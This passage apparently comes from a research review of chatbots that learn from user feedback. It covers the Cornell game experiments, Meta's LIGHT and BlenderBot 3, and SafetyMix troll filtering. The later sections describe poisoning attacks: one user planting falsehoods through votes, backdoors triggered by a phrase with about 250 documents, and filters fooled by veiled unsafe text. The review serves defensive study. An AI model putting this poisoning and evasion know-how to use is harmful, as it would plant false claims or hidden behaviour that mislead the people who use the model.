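So the null results from Kojima and from Chen show that the players' new habits didn't help the old model, but those habits may still have helped with the new one. Recruiting newcomers at the end and randomly assigning them to the first or last model would test this. Suhr and Artzi mention completely new users as a question for further study, but none of the three experiments included such a test.

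The tutorials may also have hidden some adaptation. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), a study of a robotic hand that shares control with its user, participants took an average of 306 seconds to finish the tasks in their first trial and 235 seconds in their third, with most of the gain coming by the second. The researchers varied the order of the three control programs so that practice wouldn't favour any one of them. Cornell's players had already passed a tutorial and a quiz before their first recorded game, so their fastest learning was probably over.

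### What the control costs

The costs given in the three Cornell papers total about $56,000, including several side experiments. Suhr and Artzi spent $16,769.46 comparing five training methods, more than they spent on their main experiment, because each method needed its own 200 games in nearly every round. At their average of $2.91 a game, the frozen control's 571 games cost only about $1,660, plus the grading.

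A company that already has users wouldn't have to pay them to play, but it would be giving some of them a worse product. In MultiRef, players given the old model won a third of their games instead of four-fifths, and missed out on the bonuses for winning. The problem is worse when the starting model is weak. Suhr and Artzi also tried an agent with about a quarter of the usual initial training data. It improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, but players rated only 2% of their first-round games with it positively.

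Kongsilp used simulated players, which avoids both drawbacks. Suhr and Artzi objected that a simulator doesn't capture how real users adapt, which is what a frozen control is meant to measure.

### How far the results reach

I think these experiments are good evidence only that a model can improve a great deal at one task by learning from the people who do the task with it.

 

All three tasks are games with clear goals. Chen and colleagues note that their models specialized in MultiRef and probably lost some other abilities. The controls measured only performance in the game, so they couldn't have revealed such a loss.

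The feedback was also unusually good because players had a reason to be honest and paid attention. In MultiRef, each reaction also came immediately and concerned one small action. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for similar signals in logs of ordinary chatbot conversations. They found that training on the content of users' follow-up messages helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

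In a small group, a few people can skew the results. Players' messages to the best MultiRef model became longer and more varied in the later rounds, but Chen and colleagues traced the change to three unusual workers out of 33. Three hostile workers could presumably have had a large effect too. Chen and colleagues warn that a malicious user might teach such a system harmful behaviour by praising harmful answers, though none of the three studies tested this.

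Even cooperative players can teach a model something undesirable. Over the 14 rounds of Kojima's experiment, the model's instructions became shorter and its vocabulary shrank. This was partly an improvement, because the model stopped mentioning things that weren't there. But it also began to leave out landmarks that people needed to find a card. Vague instructions made up 8 of 100 sampled failures in the first round and 26 of 100 in the last. Because failures became much rarer overall, this was roughly 5% of all instructions at the start and 7% at the end. Kojima and colleagues suggest that followers may have made up for missing details by exploring, in which case vague instructions would have counted as successes in the training data.

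### Later studies, with and without the control

Much of the work since then has no frozen control because it never returns the retrained model to the people it learned from. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on recorded conversations and evaluated the result on standard benchmarks. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also used a fixed set of conversations and left continual learning from a deployed model to future work. Because a benchmark's questions are fixed, it can show that a model has improved without users' adaptation affecting the result, but it can't show what happens when people change their requests in response to the new model.

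*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, found that neither side adapted in 23 of them and that people and machines adapted to each other in only seven. The review adds that "almost nothing scores the loop", meaning that researchers rarely test whether mutual adaptation improves the partnership over time.

Some recent studies use parts of the Cornell design. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), 283 paid participants chatted with two unlabelled assistants whose replies appeared side by side in random positions. In comparisons between the original assistant and one trained with a simulator that imitates users, people preferred the trained one 58.1% of the time. The comparison was blind and included an unchanged model, but it followed a single stage of training, so users had no series of versions to adapt to.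 *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) comes closer to studying learning in use. It randomly assigned 34 people to an assistant that adapted to them, one that stayed the same or a mixture, and disguised the study's purpose so that expectations wouldn't affect their ratings.

*In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) describes a study without such a group. It tested a browser extension that suggests next steps in a web search and updates itself whenever the user accepts or discards a suggestion. Eighteen people used it for three weeks, with suggestions turned off in the first week. After they were turned on, the average search session fell from 6.8 queries to 5.2. The researchers credit personalisation, but the study's design can't confirm that.

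The extension did learn something about its users. On the last fifth of each person's recorded actions, the personalised model predicted the next action correctly 38.7% of the time, against 31.2% for the best generic model. But the suggestions and the learning started together, so an extension that never learned might have shortened the sessions just as much. People may also have had different things to look up in the later weeks. Randomly assigning each session to the original or updated model could have shown whether the learning itself shortened the sessions.

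## LIGHT and BlenderBot 3: learning from public volunteers

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) ran two projects that fall between Cornell's paid games and the open release of Tay. Unpaid members of the public talked to a chatbot after accepting terms that let the researchers use and publish the conversations. The researchers retrained their models in batches, so an insult could not change a model's weights right away. The models are now obsolete, but few companies have published as much about what chatbots learn from the public.

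### A game that collects conversations

LIGHT is a free text game set in a medieval fantasy world. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues used it to train dialogue models in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020). The game gives the player and a model one character each, with a backstory and a location. An episode consists of six in-character messages from each of them. The player can then move to a new place, wait for someone new to arrive, switch to a new pair of characters or quit.

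LIGHT has no thumbs-up button, so its models learned by imitation, treating whatever the player wrote as the right reply to the previous message. This makes sense in a game where the player and the model both play characters, and a player can give a good reply even to a bad line. An automatic scorer awarded stars for messages that suited the player's character, and the stars counted towards a public leaderboard, which gave players a reason to play their parts well.

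The deployed models picked each reply from a list that the researchers had checked for offensive language, so a hostile player could at most influence which approved line the model chose.

The researchers trained the first round of models on conversations between paid crowdworkers. For the second round they added 50,982 examples from players, and for the third another 180,010. They tested each round's model by having it pick a player's actual next line from 20 candidates. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 84.6% and then 87.6%. By the time the researchers froze the data, 13,188 people had played. The only cost of collection was advertising, which came to about a fifth of the price of crowdworkers' messages.

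### What the continue rate measures

The researchers also tested whether people enjoyed talking to the model, since picking the right line from a list doesn't show that. They chose a model at random for each episode and recorded whether the player went on to another episode. Players continued after 68% to 75% of episodes, depending on the model. Models trained without any player data stayed in the pool during the second round, so they worked much like a frozen control.

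| Change | Effect on the continue rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Adding players' conversations to the training data | +1.3 ± 0.7 |
| Training the model not to repeat earlier lines | +2.6 ± 1.3 |
| Adjusting how generic its replies are | +2.5 ± 1.1 |
| Using a model about seven times larger | −3.2 ± 0.7 |
| Offering more choices between episodes | +3.3 ± 1.6 |

The small benefit from players' data adds up over repeated episodes. If a player has a 70% chance of continuing after each episode, they complete 1 / (1 − 0.70), or about 3.3, episodes on average. At 71.3%, the average is about 3.5. The researchers published continue rates only for the second round, so we don't know whether the 180,010 later examples kept anyone playing longer.

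Every player supplies this implicit feedback, but it combines the effects of everything that makes people stay. The new menu of choices had a larger estimated effect than learning from 50,982 examples, even though the model stayed the same when the menu was introduced. The menu result comes from a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the audience could account for some of it.

The larger model's poor result was a surprise, and Shuster and colleagues paid crowdworkers to find out why. The workers marked its messages as contradictory, mistaken about its identity or off topic less often than the smaller model's. But they marked 5.3% of its messages as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% for the smaller model. Their overall ratings of the two were almost identical. The smaller model would be the better choice for keeping people playing, even though it was less accurate.

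Because a new model is drawn for each episode, a player who quits after two dull conversations and then a good one counts against the good model. This probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Enthusiasts also count for more than other players, because someone who plays 40 episodes supplies 40 observations.

### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

On 5 August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website. It could search the internet and keep notes on past conversations. Unlike the LIGHT models, it wrote its own replies.

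Visitors had to be adults in the US. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), they had to acknowledge that the demo was for research and entertainment and that the bot could make untrue or offensive statements. They also had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. A banner shown throughout the conversation warned of the bot's faults, and a checkbox beside it let people withhold particular conversations from the shared data (Xu, Ju and colleagues, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023).

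Each reply had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. Users who pressed thumbs-down saw a list of reasons, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical", and could then explain in words.

*Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that within days BlenderBot 3 had repeated Jewish stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of fundamental AI research, called the replies painful to see but defended the demo as necessary research. *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022) also covered her defence.

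Nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether users had taught Tay its worst lines. Visitors to BlenderBot 3, however, couldn't have changed its weights, because on 8 August Meta had collected 70,000 conversations and still described training on them as a future step. The bot's offensive replies must therefore have come from its original training, its web searches, its notes or the conversation itself.

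Pineau also reported that visitors had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate. This figure is a poor measure of how often the bot was offensive, because visitors reacted to few of its messages. Between August and mid-November, only 31% of users gave any feedback. They rated about 4.5% of the bot's messages and flagged 0.1% as inappropriate. When Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of messages, the workers found 1.1% inappropriate, eleven times the share that users had flagged.

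The same workers rated 83% of the bot's messages as good, but only 66% of the humans'. The researchers called a conversation adversarial if a safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages. By that definition, 26% of the 227,637 conversations were adversarial; with a 1% cutoff, 47% would have been. At either cutoff, many visitors seem to have ignored the promise they made before chatting.

### Filtering out hostile users

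Meta had prepared for hostile feedback. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SafetyMix, a test of how much damage such feedback does and how much of that damage a filter can undo. SafetyMix tests a classifier rather than a chatbot. The classifier is a small model that labels messages as safe or unsafe.

The researchers took 200 messages that crowdworkers had already labelled correctly and divided them among simulated users, with about ten messages each. Some users were honest "helpers", who kept the correct labels, and others were hostile "trolls", who had 80% of their labels reversed. The researchers trained the classifier on all these labels and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. They weighted safe and unsafe messages equally, so a classifier that labelled every message safe would have an error of 50%.

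With helpers alone, the error was 4%. When half the users were trolls, it rose to 31%.

The best filter works like this:

1. Split the training messages into several parts.
2. Set one part aside, train a model on the others, and have it predict the labels in the part set aside. Repeat until every message has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.
3. For each user, count how often the prediction disagrees with the user's label.
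4. If the share of disagreements is above a threshold, discard everything from that user.
5. For the users who remain, discard only the individual labels that disagree with the prediction.
6. Train the final classifier on what is left.

If the threshold is 50%, a user who disagrees with the predictions on seven out of ten messages loses all ten, while a user who disagrees on two loses only those two.

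A model trained partly on trolls' labels can catch trolls because false labels are still in the minority. If half the users are trolls who reverse 80% of their labels, 40% of all labels are false, and the model learns mostly from the other 60%. If trolls made up 70% of users, 56% of the labels would be false, and the filter would probably begin to discard the helpers.

This filter cut the error from 31% to 12%. Removing only individual labels left the error at 19%. Removing only whole users left it at 23%, partly because this also discarded trolls' correct labels. Even a perfect filter would have left an error of 8%, since removing false labels also leaves less data.

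| Users in the training data | No filter | Remove labels | Remove users | Remove both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Half reverse most labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Half mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Half supply only veiled unsafe text, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

### Why the filter failed

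Filtering made matters worse in the last row of the table, which covers the users Ju and colleagues called "gaslight trolls". These users supply only unsafe text that is hard to recognize as unsafe, such as an insult without rude words, and always mark it safe.

The filter compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on the rest of the data. The helpers supply only ordinary text, so that data contains no correctly labeled veiled insults. A model trained on veiled insults marked safe will predict "safe" for the next one, which matches the troll's label and makes the troll look like a reliable user. When the researchers removed individual labels, they caught only 12% of the false ones, and 71% of the labels they removed were correct.

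Ju and colleagues offer this explanation as only part of the answer, and it doesn't account for every result. Filtering out whole users removed 63% of the false labels and no correct ones, yet the error rose to 38%. One would expect the error to fall between those for no filter and perfect removal.

SafetyMix used a classifier with 128 million weights and 200 examples. A company could now check labels with a language model that already recognises most veiled insults, which would probably help a great deal. But the model would still miss a false label if it misclassified the text in the same way.

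The researchers also developed a softer method, which combines the evidence about a message with the evidence about the person:

score = *α* × *f* + (1 − *α*) × *g*

Here *f* is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over that user's other messages, and *α* sets the balance between them. For example, if a label has an *f* of 0.4 and *α* is 0.5, the score is 0.65 for a user whose other labels average 0.9, and 0.3 for a user whose other labels average 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, the filter keeps the first user's label and discards the second's.

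Ju and colleagues tried a version of this on real conversations from the BlenderBot 3 demo. Crowdworkers had judged 31% of the human messages in the sample to be poor, and 42% of those, or about 13% of the total, to be rude or inappropriate. Considering a person's other messages helped the method find the poor ones. But these messages carried no labels from users, so the test didn't show that the filter could detect false feedback from real people.

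### Honest people who disagree

A filter that removes people for disagreeing will also remove some who are right. In the main SafetyMix test, the combined filter caught 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were false. If trolls supplied 100 of the 200 labels and reversed 80 of them, the filter removed about 66 false labels and 57 correct ones. At most 20 of those correct labels came from trolls, so at least 37 came from the helpers.

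This loss did little harm to the classifier, because the helpers all agreed with each other and the remaining labels contained the same information. Real people, however, have reasons for disagreeing. Suppose a chatbot repeats a stereotype about a small religious group, and members of the group mark it as inappropriate while most other visitors don't. A model trained on everyone's reactions will predict approval. The filter will then count the objections as errors, and may discard everything else those members said.

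The BlenderBot data contains a lot of disagreement that could be of this kind. Of the replies that visitors had flagged as inappropriate, crowdworkers rated 46% as good. Some visitors were probably careless or joking, and some may have noticed something that two out of three crowdworkers missed, but the ratings don't show which.

People can still give honest feedback in hostile conversations. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the replies that visitors had liked and 77% of those that visitors hadn't rated, so a thumbs-up carried some information even there. Similarly, when LIGHT's researchers discarded the episodes in which players had acted worst, accuracy fell slightly, from 87.1% to 86.7%, and a stricter cutoff lowered it to 85.4%.

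I think a developer who filters by user should at least have people read a random sample of what the filter removed. Ju and colleagues mention that developers could also let trusted users settle disputes, much as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism.

### From visitors' clicks to BlenderBot 3x

Meta's researchers trained the next version, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations collected up to 17 November 2022. Training a smaller trial model to imitate the humans made it worse, although the same approach had worked in LIGHT. A third of the human messages were bad, so this isn't surprising.

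Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether people would call a reply good or bad. They had 94,428 reactions from visitors and 22,928 judgements from paid crowdworkers. Training on visitors' reactions alone gave 80.7% accuracy, and removing unreliable users raised this to 82.0%. Training on the crowdworkers' judgements alone gave 88.8%, and combining the two gave 89.2%. In a separate check, a model trained on fewer than 2,000 paid judgements did slightly better than one trained on all the visitors' reactions. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers' data, because crowdworkers also supplied the answers that counted as correct.

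The reward model then labelled the bot's past replies as good or bad, including the great majority that no visitor had rated. Training made the good replies more likely. For each token of a bad reply, it picked an alternative that the bot was also likely to produce and raised that alternative's probability relative to the original token's. As a precaution, the researchers discarded the positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages. They then generated new replies with the updated bot, labelled them in the same way and trained again, for three passes in all.

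The researchers compared the full-sized models by having each version write the next reply in 213 real conversations that they hadn't used to train the reward model. Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the old model's replies as good. The figure rose to 88.7% after one pass, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. Because every version answered the same messages, changes in the visitors can't explain the improvement. But the researchers chose only conversations that were safe up to that point, so this comparison doesn't show how the new model handled hostile people.

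They also put the new model on the public site and compared visitors' reactions to the two versions over 957 conversations.

| Visitors' reactions, as a share of the bot's messages | BlenderBot 3 | BlenderBot 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 2.12% | 3.47% |
| Thumbs down | 1.63% | 1.40% |
| Marked off topic | 0.67% | 0.30% |
| Marked nonsensical | 0.38% | 0.52% |
| Marked repetitive | 0.15% | 0.26% |

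If the conversations were of normal length and split evenly between the models, the new model got about 80 more thumbs up and 13 fewer thumbs down. The difference in thumbs down could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues don't report assigning visitors at random, and a few people could have given many of the extra thumbs up.

Visitors and crowdworkers also disagreed about which model gave more nonsensical replies. Visitors marked the new model's replies as nonsensical slightly more often than the old model's, while crowdworkers found nonsense in 2.5% of the new model's replies and 4.6% of the old model's.

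In trials with the smaller model, training on the reward model's labels made replies better overall but no safer, so safety needed separate work. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64% to 60%. The researchers suggest that the reward covered too many other qualities and that some replies labelled good were unsafe.

They then taught the small model to change the subject when a conversation turned unsafe. In the first attempt, the model learned one stock sentence and used it far too often, and its quality score fell from 90% to 40%. After they varied the sentence and added examples of safe conversations in which changing the subject was wrong, the score returned to 90%. More than 99% of replies were safe according to a classifier, so that figure depends on what the classifier could recognise.

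### Who volunteered

A public chatbot learns from people who hear about it, decide to try it, agree to share their conversations and bother to press a feedback button, and each of these steps changes the mix of people.

LIGHT's players had answered adverts for a fantasy game, and they wrote differently from the crowdworkers who had supplied the original conversations. They used "stab" 8.5 times as often and "smiles" 12.9 times as often, and wrote less about farms and harvests. A model trained on their messages learns what people who like adventure games want, which suits the game but would be a poor guide to what other people want.

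Before launching BlenderBot 3, Meta brought in some visitors through a small advertising campaign. Xu and colleagues found that these visitors were much less hostile, and less interested in divisive politics or in Meta itself, than the people who arrived after the news coverage. A company that tests a chatbot on visitors recruited through ads could badly underestimate how people will behave once the chatbot is in the news.

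Giving feedback also interrupts the conversation. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, paid 40 people $100 each to try the bot and talk about it for 90 minutes. Most said they were willing to help research by giving feedback, but one participant said they wouldn't stop to evaluate the chat, explaining, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it." People who do stop may be less absorbed or more annoyed than the rest.

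Small details of the page can affect what people report. Half of the participants saw a version with a simple drawn face, and on average they rated the bot more favourably on all but one question. Most of them didn't think the face had affected them.

Meta published BlenderBot 3x's results in June 2023, along with more than 353,000 conversations from people who had agreed to share them. The project page by Xu and colleagues describes the collection in the past tense, while the older page, ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*, still calls the demo live. Neither gives a closing date. Meta AI had planned to keep releasing improved models to the public to find more mistakes, but the published comparison covers only one such release. It therefore can't show whether errors would build up or correct themselves over repeated cycles, a question Ju and colleagues had left open.

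## Poisoned feedback: testing how much one user can change a model

The simulated trolls in SafetyMix attacked only a small classifier. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) studied a model closer to a modern chatbot. They tested whether one user, who can only write prompts and vote on the replies, can plant a falsehood that the model later repeats to everyone. A few hundred votes were often enough to make a small model prefer a false statement to an ordinary one. They didn't attack a commercial chatbot, so it's unknown whether the method would work on one.

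### What the attacker controls

Developers have had three reasons to consider votes fairly safe to train on. Everyone else's votes should outweigh one person's. Many researchers also believed that training on votes changes a model's style more than its knowledge. And users can vote only on what the model has written, so they can't insert text of their own.

The last reason is weak, because chatbots usually write what people ask them to. The attacker gets the model to state the falsehood in some conversations and votes for those responses. If the developer trains on those votes, the model may become more likely to state the falsehood when other people ask about the subject. Hilel and colleagues tried two versions of this attack, one with prompts closer to the questions other people would ask.

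The researchers generated the malicious conversations themselves and mixed them with ordinary feedback from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated replies. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the mixture. Zephyr had already trained on UltraFeedback, so the ordinary feedback should have changed it very little. This made the effect of the poison easier to see, but it also meant the ordinary feedback did little to counteract it.

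The main training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. For each vote, training tries to lower

loss = 1 − σ( *f* × *β* × [log(*p* / *q*) − *z*] )

where *f* is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, *q* is the probability that the original model gives to it, and *z* measures how far the new model has drifted from the original on that prompt. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers set *β*, which balances the votes against staying close to the original model, to 0.1.

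If we ignore *z*, the loss for a reply with a thumbs-up starts at 0.5, because *p* equals *q* at first. If the model becomes four times as likely to give that reply, the loss falls to about 0.47. The formula has no term for whether the reply is true or how the user got the model to write it.

In a 2026 revision, the researchers also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one reply in each pair marked as better.

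### How often the model chose the falsehood

The researchers first measured what an attacker could do with direct access to the training data. They wrote false statements about two made-up animals and added them to the data as replies with a thumbs-up. After training on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials, compared with about 5% before training. Ordinary users don't have this access, so 97% is an upper limit on how often their attack could succeed.

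The next table covers only the ordinary user, who writes prompts and votes.

| False content | Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | Chose it without poison | Chose it with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up animals, first version of the attack | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% |
| Made-up animals, prompts closer to later questions | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 65% |
| Financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
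| Financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The financial news test, the most thorough part of the study, used four false headlines, such as one about a sudden rise in US unemployment. The researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 0 to 1,000 and the number of ordinary ones from 0 to 10,000, and trained 240 models for each combination. They report success rates of 75–87% with 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples, although the rate was slightly lower in the case in the table where the poisoned examples were most diluted by ordinary ones.

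The insecure code left out a check that protects a connection from eavesdroppers. Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred poisoned votes are enough to change the code a model writes, but this experiment used 2,000, or 40% of the training data, so it doesn't show what a few hundred would do.

### What the multiple-choice test can miss

In the tests on animals and news, the researchers gave the model a question with one false and one ordinary answer, and recorded which answer the model assigned a higher probability. A score of 65% therefore means that the false answer was rated more probable in 65% of these comparisons, not that the model would produce it on its own in 65% of conversations. For the made-up animals, the ordinary answers were the model's guesses about an unfamiliar word, so the poisoned feedback didn't have to override any firm knowledge.

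The test may also have been too similar to the training. The study's configuration lists the same file of false statements for both training and evaluation, so some test answers may have repeated sentences that had already earned the model a thumbs-up, even though the questions were worded differently.

The revised study added open-ended questions and used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the answers contained the planted claim or showed its influence. The attack was much weaker on this test. For this test, the researchers also cut the learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) to a fifth and made three passes through the data instead of one, to keep the model from collapsing. This suggests that the settings behind the multiple-choice results could have left a model unable to write normal replies, which a developer would probably notice.

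The researchers checked general ability with TinyMMLU, a short multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In the test with direct access, the score barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%. However, this kind of exam can miss damage to a model's writing.

The training method also seems to matter a lot. The attack succeeded only 11% and 5% of the time with DPO, although the researchers describe these results as comparable to KTO's.

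### Does the number or the share matter?

In the tests on made-up animals, one training example in ten was poisoned. To match that share at a company that trains on ten million votes, an attacker would need a million poisoned votes, far more than one person could cast by hand. But if the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, 200 might still be enough.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training text comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a particular phrase. The phrase is called a trigger, and the hidden behaviour it sets off is called a backdoor. The attack worked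 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at no size with 100. The 250 documents had a similar effect on all the models, though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model, that is, trained it further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

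A likely reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the response. Souly and colleagues also suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. When each step included more poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total.

Applied to votes, this reasoning suggests that an attacker would have the most influence on obscure subjects. Suppose someone casts 200 votes for a false claim about a medicine that nobody else asks about. A million votes on recipes and spreadsheets would do little to contradict it. If the claim is instead about a popular phone, and 20,000 honest people vote against it, the attacker has only about 1% of the votes on that subject. An attacker's influence may therefore depend on their share of the votes on a subject rather than their share of all votes.

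Even unrelated votes seem to weaken the poisoning somewhat, though. In Hilel and colleagues' test, false financial news gained 58 percentage points when 1,000 poisoned examples were mixed with 2,000 ordinary ones, and 41 points when they were mixed with 10,000.

Ordinary data can also make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the model had written while instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list included the name Michael. The trained model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 normal lists, whose requests included another name or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, but still never did so for other names.

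Their explanation is that the poisoned data always combines two features, the number task and the name. With only this data, training links German mainly to the task, which is absent from ordinary questions. The normal lists show that the task alone doesn't go with German, so the model links German to the name. A simple formula for the strength of the backdoor is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

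where *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison except for the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an *L* of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.03.

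Clarke and colleagues needed about 500 poisoned lists to produce the backdoor when they used 100,000 clean ones. This fits the idea that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned lists. But they trained on example replies, not votes, so their result doesn't establish 500 as a threshold for a feedback system.

Other results suggest that the share of poisoned data can matter too. Clarke and colleagues cite an attack by Rando and Tramèr on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences supply the reward. Poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a backdoor that worked for harmful requests in general. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker may need a large poisoned set to mislead RLHF on a fixed dataset.

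How much one user can change a model also depends on what the attacker wants. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared poisoned models with matched clean ones and found that overall quality fell further as the poisoned share of the data grew. Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything has to counteract all the ordinary data, whereas someone planting a backdoor or an obscure false claim may have very little data to counteract.

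### What a certificate guarantees

Testing a few attacks can't rule out a more harmful one. A certificate of robustness is a mathematical proof that no attack of a specified kind can do more than a certain amount of harm. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates that cover attackers who watch a system learn and adapt their poisoned data as it changes.

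In their setup, a rule updates the model's parameters *θ* to *θ*′ after each new piece of data. With a fixed probability *ε*, the attacker chooses that piece of data from a permitted set. Let *h*(*θ*) be the harm done by a model with parameters *θ*. The researchers choose another function, *λ*(*θ*), which works like an account of damage carried over between updates, and calculate

*B* = the largest possible value of *h*(*θ*) + E[*λ*(*θ*′)] − *λ*(*θ*)

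over all parameters and all permitted poison, where E means the average over chance. The long-run average harm can't exceed *B*. To see why, rearrange the definition to get *h*(*θ*) ≤ *B* + *λ*(*θ*) − E[*λ*(*θ*′)] for every update. If you add up this inequality over many updates, each *λ* term cancels with the next one, leaving only the first and last. Dividing by the number of updates makes that remainder shrink towards zero, provided *λ* stays within limits.

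The guarantee is strong because it covers every strategy the attacker could use, including ones that nobody has thought of. The attacker may even know everything about the model. But the guarantee holds only under these assumptions:

- the chance that a piece of data is poisoned is fixed and known
- each poisoned example stays within known limits
- the developer knows the exact update rule and has a good model of the honest data.

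The researchers calculated certificates only for estimating averages and for linear models, which score an input by adding up weighted features. Their tests included a linear reward model trained on ratings of chatbot replies, with 1–5% of the data poisoned. The attacks they tried did less harm than the certified maximum, as expected. They left deep networks, including those behind chatbots, to future work.

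A developer would also have to choose the measure of harm carefully. In the image tests, it was the average error on ordinary data. If an attack makes the answer to one question in 100,000 always wrong, it adds only 0.001 percentage points to an average error rate. The mathematics allows a developer to measure harm on particular questions instead, but someone has to decide in advance which questions need protecting.

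A related guarantee limits the number of false votes instead of the probability that each vote is false. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who reverses at most *C* votes over *K* rounds of learning. The attacker adds a term proportional to *C* to the upper bound on total loss, so the added loss per round is bounded in proportion to *C*/*K*. By this measure, 200 reversed votes matter less as honest votes accumulate. But this result also assumes linear rewards, and it measures overall performance, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a fixed number of examples can plant one narrow behaviour.

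### What carries over to a live product

Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen data into the training set, not producing enough of it. A product that trains on users' votes makes it easier to get data in, but its developer may discard most of the votes. If the developer trains on a random 1% of votes, an attacker who casts 200 should expect about two to be used, and would need to cast about 20,000 for 200 to be used.

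Companies may also use votes less directly than Hilel and colleagues did. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers trained models to predict users' votes. They considered these predictions too easy to exploit to train the chatbot on them directly, so they used them only as extra scores for ranking possible replies. A few hundred false votes would have to change the predictions enough to affect the ranking, which is probably harder than changing a model trained on the votes.

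Filters could also stop much of the attack. A developer could limit how many votes each account contributes, or discard votes on replies that mostly repeat text from the user's prompt. An attacker could respond with more accounts and less obvious prompts. Filters that compare users with one another would have trouble with obscure subjects, where there may be no honest votes to compare with the attacker's. SafetyMix's filter had similar trouble with veiled insults.

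Repeated training could weaken an attack or reinforce it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened their backdoors. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted during initial training survived later clean training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Comparison models trained without poison never showed the planted behaviour. In a product that learns from votes, honest users who notice a falsehood can vote it down, while the attacker can keep voting for it. If the falsehood is obscure, too few honest users may notice it for their votes to correct it.

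These studies give developers good reason to treat votes as untrusted data. They don't show how many votes it would take to change a particular commercial model. The number depends on the model's filters, training method and mix of votes, all of which its developer could test.

### A safe way to test it

A developer can use copies of the model isolated from the product, and a harmless falsehood such as a made-up animal, to run this experiment without exposing anyone to a poisoned model. The copies should go through the same filters and training as the real product, because otherwise the results might not apply to it.

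To separate number from share, the developer has to vary both. In this small example, the cells give the poisoned share.

| Poisoned votes | 10,000 votes in all | 100,000 votes in all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% (clean comparison) | 0% (clean comparison) |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% |

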